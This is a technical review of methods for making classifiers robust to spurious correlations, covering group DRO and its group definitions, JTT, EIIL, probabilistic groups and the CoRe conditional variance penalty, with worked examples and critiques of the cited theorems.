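To explain these differences, Alloula and colleagues asked how closely each set of groups, suitably weighted, could reproduce the unbiased test distribution. Class, spurious attribute and second attribute have two values each, which makes eight cells, and the unbiased distribution gives each an eighth of the examples. If reweighting gives cell $j$ a share $p_j$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unbiased distribution is

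$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \tfrac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}.$$

The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its numbers follow this formula. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly. The table shows the divergence for the X-rays. Each row combines two cells, one from each class.

| | Training data | Disease and pacemaker groups balanced | Unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
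| First sex, follows the correlation | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| First sex, breaks it | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| Second sex, follows it | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Second sex, breaks it | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| Divergence | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

Balancing the four groups formed by disease and pacemaker lowers the divergence from 0.527 to 0.113. Balancing by sex alone leaves it at 0.527, since between 80% and 95% of the examples follow the correlation between disease and pacemaker however the sexes are weighted. Adding sex to the four groups brings the divergence to zero. The paper attributes the 0.113 left by the four groups to a new correlation between sex and disease, but its proportions don't produce one. After balancing, one sex makes up 37% of the examples with the disease and 37% of those without it. The remaining divergence comes from an unequal mix of the sexes, especially among the examples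 that break the correlation between disease and pacemaker.

Across the four datasets, the strength of the correlation between the lowest achievable divergence and AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. Nearly all the group definitions have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groups that can break the spurious feature's link with the class and groups that can't. The theoretical bound that the paper cites is also loose. It allows the test error to exceed the training error by $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence. This is 51 percentage points for groups that can't break the link and 24 for groups that can.

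The measure also doesn't explain why bad groups lowered performance. Random groups leave the divergence unchanged, so they should make no difference, yet they generally made performance worse. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods are simply worse than average-loss training on the same data. Tuning may have contributed, because they tuned the settings for average-loss training and used them for every method. They set the penalty on the parameters to 0.0001, the usual strength, and in earlier tests on CelebA group DRO had gained nothing at that strength.

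The choice of groups affects fairness as well as average performance. Averaged over the datasets and the two reweighting methods, accuracy on the worse-off value of the second attribute was 77.9% with groups based on the class and the spurious attribute, compared with 69.4% with groups based on the second attribute itself and 70.5% with average-loss training. So to help the worse-off sex, a developer should group the X-rays by disease and pacemaker rather than by sex. This requires knowing about the pacemakers, and calculating the divergence requires already knowing how the test data differ.

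### Groups that mix opposite cases

Groups can also fail when they are related to the spurious attribute but do not divide the data by its values. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two classes, a two-valued spurious attribute and two groups.

| Share of examples in class 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute = 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Attribute = 1 | 0% | 50% |

In both groups, class 0 is 50 percentage points more common when the attribute is 0. If the two attribute values are equally common within each group, every mixture of the groups has the same 50-point difference. Group 2 contains examples that would weaken the correlation, but group DRO can't give them more weight without also giving more weight to the examples that support it.

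They built a similar trap from CelebA. One group contained dark-haired men and equal numbers of blond and dark-haired women, but no blond men. The other contained all the blond men, an equal number of dark-haired men, and 48,749 dark-haired women, but no blond women. Here, putting about 31% of the weight on the first group does break the correlation, because 8% of both men and women would then be blond. But group DRO sets its weights by loss, which need not lead to that weighting.

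Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, also changes the weights of examples within each group. About once per pass through the data, it ranks each group's examples by loss and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. It does this for a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups. With the setting used for MultiNLI, the fraction is 18% for a group that makes up a tenth of the data and 11% for one that makes up half.

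The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. "Correct groups" combine the class with the spurious attribute, and test accuracy is always computed over these groups. The third dataset contains about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Its spurious attribute is the variety of English, as predicted by a classifier.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
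|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

The imperfect groups for CelebA and MultiNLI were designed to cause problems for group DRO. The tweets were grouped more naturally, by variety of English but not by class. As with the pacemakers, leaving out the class removed nearly all the benefit of group DRO.

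Group-conditional DRO recovers much of the loss, but its average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3%, compared with 95.8% for group DRO on the same imperfect groups. Like CVaR, it is also likely to give extra weight to examples with wrong class labels. Choosing the settings on validation data still required the correct groups.

### Proxies, wrong labels and uncertain labels

Group DRO can still help when the spurious attribute is unlabelled but a related attribute is labelled. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" labels in place of gender labels. They also added four distracting attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Together with hair colour, these five attributes make 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the gender labels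 and 37.8% for average-loss training with the same penalty.

The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the 7.8-point loss came from the proxy and how much from the extra groups. Alloula and colleagues found that extra groups were fairly harmless by themselves. Neither randomly splitting each useful group in two nor using finer categories of gender and religion in CivilComments made a significant difference. If a developer suspects several attributes and has enough data, a finer grouping that includes them all is probably safer than a coarse one that may miss the cause.

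When Alloula and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 50% of the group labels, the performance of group DRO and resampling declined noticeably only above 10%, and was still better than that of average-loss training at 50%. The errors affected only the attribute labels, so the models still trained on the correct class for every example.

Waterbirds illustrates why this works. If 5% of the background labels were wrong, about 53 waterbirds on water would be labelled as on land, and about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would be labelled as on water. About half of the group labelled as waterbirds on land would then actually be on water. With equal weight on each group, waterbirds that are really on land would receive about 25% of the total weight on waterbirds, compared with 50% if the labels were perfect. That is still a large improvement on their 5% share in the original data.

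Some images don't have a clear right label in the first place. A background may contain both water and land, and forcing it into one group throws information away. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let each example belong partly to several groups. If $Q_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is its loss, the objective becomes

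$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} Q_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

If a landbird is pictured on a shore and the background has a 60% probability of being water, the image counts as 0.6 of an example in the landbird-on-water group and 0.4 in the landbird-on-land group. It adds nothing to the waterbird groups because its class is known. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the formula reduces to group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

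The probabilities come from a second network, trained on a small labelled sample to recognise the spurious attribute. With labels for 988 images, or 5% of CelebA's validation set, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4%, while group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation images.

Ghosal and Li isolated the effect of the probabilities by comparing them with the single best guess of the same attribute classifier. When the whole validation set was labelled, using the probabilities raised worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds and from 88.6% to 90.0% on CelebA. Most of the other comparisons showed gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points, though one on CelebA was a tie. The attribute classifier tends to be unsure about the minority examples, which a wrong guess would put in the wrong group.

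### Several spurious features at once

Suppose a photograph's background and sharpness each match the kind of bird in 95% of training images, independently of each other, and only the background is labelled. A classifier that uses only sharpness then has a 5% error rate in each of the four groups, which are the combinations of bird and background.

| Rule | Average error | Highest error, groups by background | Highest error, groups by background and sharpness |
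|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Sharpness | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Bird | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Average-loss training does not favour either the background rule or the sharpness rule. Group DRO with background labels steers the model away from the background rule and towards the sharpness rule, which is just as fragile. The attempt to make the model robust may therefore increase its reliance on sharpness. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, is named after this pattern, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

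Labelling both attributes solves the problem in principle, since the bird rule then has the lowest worst-group error. In practice, the smallest groups soon have too few examples as spurious features are added. With two, only 0.25% of each class would break both correlations, or about nine landbirds and three waterbirds in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. With a third of the same strength, the smallest group would probably be empty.

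### Guessing the groups from a first model

When nobody has labelled the attribute, a common approach is to train a model normally and look at its mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Idrissi and colleagues included in their comparison, trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that it will learn the spurious feature. JTT then repeats the examples that this model got wrong and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset. If the first model classified the Waterbirds images by background alone, it would misclassify the 240 images in which the bird and background are mismatched. Repeating each 20 times gives 4,800 mismatched examples beside 4,555 matched ones, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

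JTT depends on how long the first network trains. A network trained for long enough fits every image and leaves no errors for JTT to use, while one stopped too early may misclassify images that are merely difficult. Wrong class labels are also a problem, since JTT would repeat a mislabelled image 20 times as well.

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses the first model's scores to search for a split of the training data into two environments, such that the best rescaling of the scores differs between them. If the model relies on the background, scaling up its scores would lower the loss on matched images and raise it on mismatched ones, so the search should tend to separate the two. A robust method such as group DRO then uses the inferred environments as its groups.

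Ghosal and Li compare these methods using figures collected from earlier work. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 63.2 | 47.2 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Probabilistic groups | Validation | 91.0 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 73.6 |
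| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 88.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 |

The baseline is weak in the comparisons where guessing from a first model appears to recover most of the benefit of group DRO on the image datasets. In the more thorough search by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT averaged 74.1% over these four datasets, compared with 73.5% for average-loss training, and was about four points worse than average-loss training on CelebA.

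Groups can also come from clustering. Zhou and colleagues divided their tweets into eight clusters by meaning. Worst-group accuracy was 34.3% with average-loss training and between 32.8% and 34.5% for two versions of group DRO that used the clusters. Group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%, though average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. A cluster of tweets on similar subjects may be unrelated to the variety of English or the class label.

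Newer methods look for exceptions in the features of a trained network. In *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an example counts as a minority example if its features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. A simple model shows when this works. Let the core feature equal the class $y$, which is 1 or −1, and let the spurious feature be $Ba$, where $a$ is also 1 or −1 and matches $y$ in a share $p$ of examples. Other features average out. The squared distance to the centre of the example's own class, minus the squared distance to the other centre, is

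$$-4\,\big[\,1 + (2p-1)\,B^2\,a\,y\,\big].$$

When $a$ matches $y$, this is always negative, so the example lies closer to its own class. When $a$ and $y$ disagree, it is positive only if $(2p-1)B^2 > 1$. To be detected, the spurious feature must therefore be at least about 1.05 times as large as the core feature at $p = 95\%$, and more than three times as large at $p = 55\%$.

The core feature is exact in this model but not in real images, where a strange-looking waterbird may lie near the landbirds whatever its background. Li and colleagues still report good results with a method that estimates an unbiased centre for each class, halfway between the means of the inferred majority and minority. It then rescales the features to bring examples close to that centre and retrains the classifier. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI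 and 79.5% on CivilComments. On chest X-rays it was 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for average-loss training and 74.5% for group DRO with labels.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the difference between an example's similarity to its own class and its similarity to the other class. It splits the training data at the median and penalises differences in loss between the two halves. It saves copies of the network at intervals, fits a new last layer to each copy on validation data with group labels, and keeps the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same labels, the influence-based reweighting of Qiao and colleagues. The earlier results come from separate papers with their own protocols.

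It is less clear that the guessed groups are responsible for the good results. In a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues guessed the groups using either the network being trained or a separate, fixed network. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the first method and 69.0% with the second. Refitting the last layer on labelled validation data brought both to between 90% and 91%, so the labelled data made up for the worse guess.

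A median split also isolates rare exceptions poorly. Even if all 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds fell into the lower half, they would make up only 10% of it. The paper's guarantee for the true groups has the same problem. It adds a penalty equal to the total variation distance between each true group and the nearest half, where a distance of 1 means no overlap. Waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of a half, so their distance is at least 0.977, and the bound allows an error rate of nearly 100%.

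### Why guessing needs an assumption

All of these methods rely on some assumption about the spurious feature. JTT and EIIL assume that the first model has learned it, and the method of Li and colleagues assumes that it is stronger than the core feature. Some such assumption is necessary because the same training data can come from situations with different core features.

Suppose that two features each agree with the label in 90% of examples, independently of each other. In one application only the first feature will keep predicting the label, and in another only the second will. If the training sets are identical, a method that uses only inputs and labels will infer the same groups and train the same model for both applications. If that model relies on the first feature, it will be right for the first application and wrong for the second. Lin and colleagues established a general result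 of this kind in 2022. Wang and colleagues write that learning a stable predictor without known environments requires either additional information or an explicit assumption about the data.

Assumptions that suit one task can fail on another with nearly the same images. Some methods treat simple features such as colour as spurious. Li and colleagues point out that this works for recognising coloured digits but fails when the task is to name the colour. Similarly, if the first model in JTT has learned the core feature, its errors are mostly hard or mislabelled images, and repeating them in training does little to reduce reliance on spurious features.

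### Labels return when it is time to choose a model

Without group labels, a developer can't tell directly whether the assumption held, which becomes a practical problem when choosing between models. Most methods that train without attribute labels still use them on validation data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Results tables don't always show this. Li and colleagues list JTT as using no group labels at all, but they report the same figures for it that Ghosal and Li mark as using validation labels.

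To measure how much these labels matter, Idrissi and colleagues reselected the settings and stopping point for the models in their main comparison, using average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Selected with attribute labels | Selected without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
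| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Without group labels for model selection, group DRO lost 14.9 points and scored 65.6%, even though it had labels for the whole training set. Average-loss training with labels for selection only scored 73.5%. JTT fell below average-loss training. This setting is somewhat artificial for group DRO, since anyone with group labels for the training set could hold some back for validation. It is realistic for JTT, because a developer who uses JTT for lack of attribute labels won't have them for validation either. One substitute is to select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which needs only class labels.

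Alloula and colleagues saw the same effect with JTT on their own datasets. On the X-rays, average-loss training gave an AUC of 0.740. JTT gave 0.791 when they selected the model using groups based on disease and pacemaker, but 0.734 when they selected it by overall accuracy. On CivilComments the corresponding figures were 0.805, 0.831 and 0.786. JTT helped without validation groups only on the coloured digits, where it raised AUC from 0.792 to 0.925.

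The validation set doesn't always need many group labels. When Ghosal and Li reduced the labelled share of the Waterbirds validation set from 100% to 5%, or about 60 images, their method's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.2%. For JTT, they cite a fall from 86.7% to 76.0%. On CelebA, where 5% is nearly a thousand images, JTT's worst-group accuracy did not fall.

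## The conditional variance penalty and why it needs repeated observations

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's method, CoRe (conditional variance regularisation), uses identifiers that link images of the same object, and penalises predictions that differ between those images. Methods that guess the groups instead need an assumption about the spurious feature.

### How the model describes an image

CoRe rests on a causal model of how images arise. The class $Y$ and the identity $\mathrm{ID}$ of the object together fix the core features $C$. The style features $S$ also depend on class and identity, but they include random variation $\varepsilon$ and a change $\Delta$ imposed from outside. Core and style features together produce the image $X$:

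$$C = k_{\text{core}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}), \qquad S = k_{\text{style}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}, \varepsilon) + \Delta, \qquad X = k_x(C, S).$$

In a medical image, $Y$ could be a disease, $\mathrm{ID}$ the patient, $C$ the signs of the disease in the tissue, and $S$ the resolution and orientation of the scan. The outside change $\Delta$ could come from the hospital's equipment. The hospital is then the domain, the setting that the data come from, and it can affect both the class and the style. If one hospital treats sicker patients and has an older scanner, blurred images will predict disease, which makes style a spurious feature. CoRe doesn't need to know which hospital made which image, and it never estimates the three functions or separates $C$ from $S$.

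The class comes before the image in this model. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that this fits labels that describe the true object, but not labels that a person assigned after looking at the image.

The model contains two strong assumptions. Outside changes affect only the style features, and the core features are identical in all images that share a class and an identity. Any difference between two such images must therefore come from style.

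### The worst case over shifts in style

The uncertainty set contains every distribution whose style features have shifted by at most $\xi$ from the training distribution $F_0$:

$$\mathcal{F}_\xi = \{F : D_{\text{style}}(F_0, F) \le \xi\}.$$

The distance is a Wasserstein distance in which a shift of $\Delta$ in an object's style counts as $\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the style features within that object. With one style feature, this is the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. Suppose that brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units between photographs of one person, and the tilt of the head has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Brightening every photograph by 20 units then counts as 4, and so does tilting every head by 4 degrees.

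A style feature that never varies within an object has a standard deviation of zero, so any shift in it counts as infinitely large and the set excludes it. CoRe can therefore protect only against changes in features that already vary between images of the same object.

With this distance, the adversary can't move the core feature at all, whereas in the plain Wasserstein ball it could flip the core feature with a smaller perturbation than it needed to flip the spurious one. Enlarging the set therefore raises the worst-case loss only for models that use style.

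Nobody observes $S$, so nobody can calculate the distance. CoRe instead measures how much the model's output varies between images of the same object.

### Computing the penalty

CoRe adds this variation to the average training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \lambda\, \hat{C}(\theta), \qquad \hat{C}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in G_j} \big(f_\theta(x_i) - \bar f_j\big)^2 .$$

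Here $n$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the number of distinct objects, $G_j$ is the set of $n_j$ images of object $j$, and $\bar f_j$ is the model's mean output on those images. The output $f_\theta$ is the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. An object is a combination of class and identity, so if the task is to detect glasses, the same person with and without glasses counts as two objects. An image with no identifier counts as its own object.

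The table works through a case with six images of four objects.

| Object | Outputs | Mean output | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 and 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean over the four objects | | | 0.2525 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty adds 0.2525 to the training loss, nearly all of it from object A. The model predicts the same class for both images of A, with probabilities of 95% and 73% in a two-class problem, but the penalty still pushes their outputs together. Objects C and D contribute nothing, whatever their outputs are.

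The objects seen once do count in the denominator. Adding 96 more of them would lower the penalty from 0.2525 to 0.0101 without changing any prediction for A or B. A value of $\lambda$ that works on one dataset may therefore be too weak on another with the same pairs and many more single images. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also have to keep all images of an object in the same training batch, because otherwise there is no variance to compute. When repeats are rare, many batches contain none, which makes the optimisation harder.

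A model can lower the penalty without depending any less on style. For example, halving every output cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves every decision unchanged. The ordinary loss limits this because it rises when correct predictions become less confident. The total variance of the outputs is the sum of the variance within objects and the variance between them, and an ordinary penalty on parameter size tends to shrink both. In their tests, raising $\lambda$ lowered the variance within objects relative to the variance between them, while a stronger penalty on the parameters did not.

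CoRe has four versions, because the penalty can use either the variance or the standard deviation of either the output or the loss. With standard deviations, the table would give a mean of 0.275, and object B would matter more relative to A. Penalising the loss instead of the output has little effect on pairs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. For example, outputs of 10 and 8 in favour of the correct class have a variance of 1, but both losses are so close to zero that their variance is about 0.00000002. In the one comparison of all four versions, the test errors differed by about half a percentage point, which was not significant. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mostly used the variance of the output.

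### Why one image of each object is not enough

The role of the repeats is clearest for a linear model with output $\theta^\top x$, when style also affects the image linearly:

$$X = k_x(C) + W S.$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the directions in which the style features change the image. For two images $x$ and $x'$ of one object, the core part cancels and the difference is $x - x' = W(S - S')$. It lies entirely in the style directions. The variance of the two outputs is

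$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\theta^\top (x - x')\big)^2,$$

so a large penalty forces the model to ignore the direction in which the two images differ.

Suppose three numbers describe each photograph: the shape of the bird, the background and the brightness. Two photographs of one waterbird are $(1, 5, 0)$ and $(1, -5, 0)$. For a model with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the variance for this pair is $25\,w_2^2$. CoRe penalises changes in the output, not the size of the weight, so even the small weight of 0.2 that made such a feature easy for ordinary training to use gives a variance of 1. The weight on shape adds nothing to the variance because shape is the same in both photographs.

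The weight on brightness also adds nothing to the penalty, because brightness didn't change between the two photographs. A single pair in which both style features change isn't enough either. If the difference is $(0, 10, 2)$, the variance is zero whenever $10 w_2 + 2 w_3 = 0$, for example with $w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = -5$. The two effects cancel on this pair, but the model's prediction would still change if only the background changed.

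Covering $q$ style directions therefore takes at least $q$ differences, none of which is a combination of the others. An object with $n_j$ images supplies at most $n_j - 1$ of them, so the number of grouped observations is the number of examples minus the number of distinct objects,

$$c = n - m.$$

The table above has $6 - 4 = 2$ grouped observations, which can cover at most two style directions. Having as many grouped observations as directions may still not be enough, since 500 pairs that differ only in brightness cover a single direction. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same threshold in simulations with a related method. With 20 spurious directions, 20 exact pairs were enough to reach the best possible accuracy.

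If no object appears twice, every variance in the formula is zero for every model, and CoRe becomes average-loss training. As with guessed groups, no other way of using the same images would fix this without a further assumption. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same point with a linear model of normally distributed features.

Repeated observations of the same bird supply the missing information. Suppose again that two features each agree with the label in 90% of examples, but one is a fixed property of the bird and the other is drawn afresh for each photograph. The fixed feature will be the same in every photograph of that bird, even when it points to the wrong class, while the other will differ between two photographs of the same bird in 18% of pairs.

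The class label can't replace the identifier. The next table compares the two rules from Waterbirds, which output 1 or −1. We assume that each bird appears in many photographs with independently chosen backgrounds, and that the bird rule misclassifies the same 10% of birds in every photograph.

| | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 5% | 10% |
| Variance within a class | 0.19 | 0.36 |
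| Variance within one bird | 0.19 | 0 |

A penalty on the variance within each class would favour classifying by background, because nearly all waterbirds share a background while some of them have unusual shapes. Only a penalty on the variance across images of the same bird favours classifying by the bird itself. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped portraits by class alone, the penalty did not improve results on test images with the spurious correlation reversed.

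### Identifiers, attribute labels and domain labels

Identifiers, attribute labels and domain labels can all help against spurious features, but they record different facts. For chest X-rays they might look like this:

| Information | What it records | Must someone name the spurious feature? | Must an object appear twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute label | Whether the patient has a pacemaker | Yes | No |
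| Domain label | Which hospital took the X-ray | No | No |
| Identifier | Which patient the X-ray shows | No | Yes, for some patients |

Attribute labels can record the wrong attribute, as they did when X-ray images were labelled by sex but the model was using drains and wires. Domain labels can be used without naming the spurious feature. Domain-adversarial networks, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen contrast with their own method, use domain labels to learn features that don't reveal which domain an image came from, but they need data from at least two known domains. If identifiers show which images are of the same object, all the data can come from one mixture of domains with no domain labels.

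Identifiers help CoRe only with features that change between repeated observations of the same object. If some patients had X-rays with the same diagnosis before and after they received a pacemaker, CoRe can train the model to ignore the pacemaker. If no patient's pacemaker status changed, CoRe can't distinguish the pacemaker from a fixed property of the patient, and it leaves the model free to use it. Likewise, if each patient went to only one hospital, the repeats contain no information about the differences between hospitals.

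Repeated observations have one advantage over group labels when the training data lacks a combination, such as waterbirds on land. In the linear model, the background changes the image in the same way for both kinds of bird, so pairs of images showing the same landbird on land and on water would be enough to remove the background's influence on predictions for waterbirds too.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses a sparse set of pairs instead of dense group labels or several training domains. But it uses pairs generated to isolate a chosen spurious attribute, so someone has to know the attribute first. CoRe can use photographs taken for other purposes.

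Identifiers also help in choosing a model. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest raising $\lambda$ until the ordinary validation loss increases considerably. This needs no attribute labels, but someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. They also suggest training one model with CoRe and one without it, then comparing the penalty's value for each on held-out repeats. A much higher value for the model trained without CoRe suggests that it relies on a style feature, even if nobody knows which one.

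### The theorem for arbitrarily strong shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved that CoRe is robust to unlimited style shifts in a partially linear model with two classes. The image may depend on the core features through any smooth function, but it must be linear in the $q$ style features, as in the formula with $W$. The classifier is logistic regression on the image. They make three further assumptions:

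- Within each object, the distribution of style has positive density in a small ball around zero, so style varies in every direction.
- The matrix $W$ has rank $q$, so the style features change the image in $q$ independent directions.
- As the dataset grows, the probability of having at least $q$ grouped observations tends to 1.

Let $L_\infty(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss as the permitted style shift grows without limit. With probability 1, training on the average loss gives a model with $L_\infty = \infty$. With an infinitely large penalty weight, CoRe's $L_\infty$ converges to the lowest value any parameters can achieve.

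The proof starts from the fact that a model is unaffected by style exactly when $W^\top\theta = 0$. If the model gives any weight to a style direction, an adversary can shift the input far enough in that direction to push the output arbitrarily far towards the wrong class, so the loss is unbounded. Average-loss training would satisfy $W^\top\theta = 0$ only if random variation in style cancelled exactly in the gradient of the training loss, which has probability zero.

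With an infinite penalty weight, CoRe allows only parameters that give the same output for all images of an object. If the differences between these images span the style directions, these are exactly the parameters with $W^\top\theta = 0$. CoRe then selects the one with the lowest average loss, which tends to the best such model as the data grow. The proof deduces that the differences span the style directions from the number of grouped observations alone, but this also requires the differences to be linearly independent, which is reasonable for continuous features that vary independently between photographs.

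The contrast between infinite and finite loss exaggerates the practical difference. Even a weight of 0.001 on a style feature makes $L_\infty$ infinite, although it would do little harm under any realistic shift. CoRe generally has infinite $L_\infty$ at any finite $\lambda$. The theorem also doesn't imply that the best robust model is accurate. A model that outputs zero for every image is perfectly robust, with a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the style directions cover everything in the image that distinguishes the classes, no robust linear model can do better.

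### The theorem for small shifts

A second theorem connects a finite penalty weight to a finite uncertainty set. It applies to general models and losses, and it uses the version of the penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss. It assumes that the expected loss is a twice continuously differentiable function of a fixed shift in style, with a bounded second derivative, and that the variance of style within an object is at most $\zeta$ in any direction. Then

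$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_F[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{F_0}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid Y, \mathrm{ID})}\Big] + O(\max\{\xi, \zeta\}).$$

To first order, minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the average loss plus a penalty with weight $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$. Suppose one style feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each object, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of that feature. The standard deviation of the loss is then 0.2. With $\xi = 4$, the adversary can shift the style by two standard deviations, or 0.2 units, which raises the loss by 0.4. The penalty is also $\sqrt{4} \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

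The error term in the theorem is too large to support this conclusion. In the example, $\max\{\xi, \zeta\}$ is 4, ten times the penalty term. In general, the penalty term is of order $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$, which is never larger than $\max\{\xi, \zeta\}$, so the theorem would still hold without the penalty term.

A more careful calculation fixes this. Because the set measures shifts relative to the natural variation, the mean squared length of a shift is at most $\xi\zeta$, or 0.04 in the example, so treating the loss as linear gives an error of order $\xi\zeta$. If the loss is also smooth within each object, replacing its slope by its standard deviation adds an error of order $\zeta\sqrt{\xi}$. Both errors are small compared with $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$ when style varies little within objects and the shift is small in absolute terms.

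The proof has another gap: it gives every object the same budget for shifts, while the uncertainty set limits only the average over objects. An adversary can therefore allocate more of the budget to the objects whose loss is most sensitive to style. The penalty should then be the square root of the mean variance instead of the mean standard deviation. If the variances in the worked example were variances of the loss, these penalties would be 0.50 and 0.275 respectively. The published penalty would underestimate the worst case when a few objects are much more sensitive than the rest. Penalising variation within objects is still the right response to small shifts, but $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$ is exact only if all objects are equally sensitive.

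The true standard deviation within each object also can't be computed exactly from real datasets. An image that is the only one of its object adds zero to the computed penalty, even if the model's output would change greatly on a second photograph. The variance computed from a pair is on average half the true variance, because it is measured around the mean of the same two outputs. Someone who wants protection up to a given $\xi$ therefore can't simply set $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$.

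### Deep networks and finite samples

Neither theorem shows that a deep network trained with CoRe will ignore style. The theorem for strong shifts covers only logistic regression with linear style effects, and its result holds in the limit as the dataset grows. The theorem for small shifts could apply to a network, but it describes the minimum of an ideal objective with unlimited data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge that a finite-sample version would need the measured loss and penalty to be close to their true values for all candidate models at once.

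That condition is hard to meet with a large network, which can give equal outputs to both images in every training pair and still react to style in new images, just as it can memorise the waterbirds on land without learning to recognise them. In the tests on small sets of portraits, the learned stability carried over only partly to new people. After CoRe training, the penalty's value was at most 0.01 on the training images but between 0.26 and 0.70 on new people, which is still far below the values of 7 to 25 for networks trained without CoRe.

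The argument about directions also fails when style acts nonlinearly. In one demonstration, each example is a point in the plane, the core feature is its distance from the centre, and the style feature is its angle. Two observations of one object lie on the same circle. The line between them can point in any direction, so a few pairs span the plane, and a linear model with an infinite penalty would have to give the same output everywhere. A small network can use a circular boundary instead. With 500 grouped observations among 20,000 examples, CoRe found such a boundary and lowered the error under shifted angles from about 58% to almost zero. The penalty can work well in nonlinear cases, but the count of $q$ observations no longer determines how many repeats are enough.

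### When core features vary within an object

The assumption that core features stay fixed within an object is often only approximately true. A bird may turn so that its beak is hidden, and a patient's pneumonia may worsen between two scans both labelled "pneumonia". The penalty then discourages the model from using the beak or the severity of the disease, because it applies to any feature that differs between the images, core or spurious.

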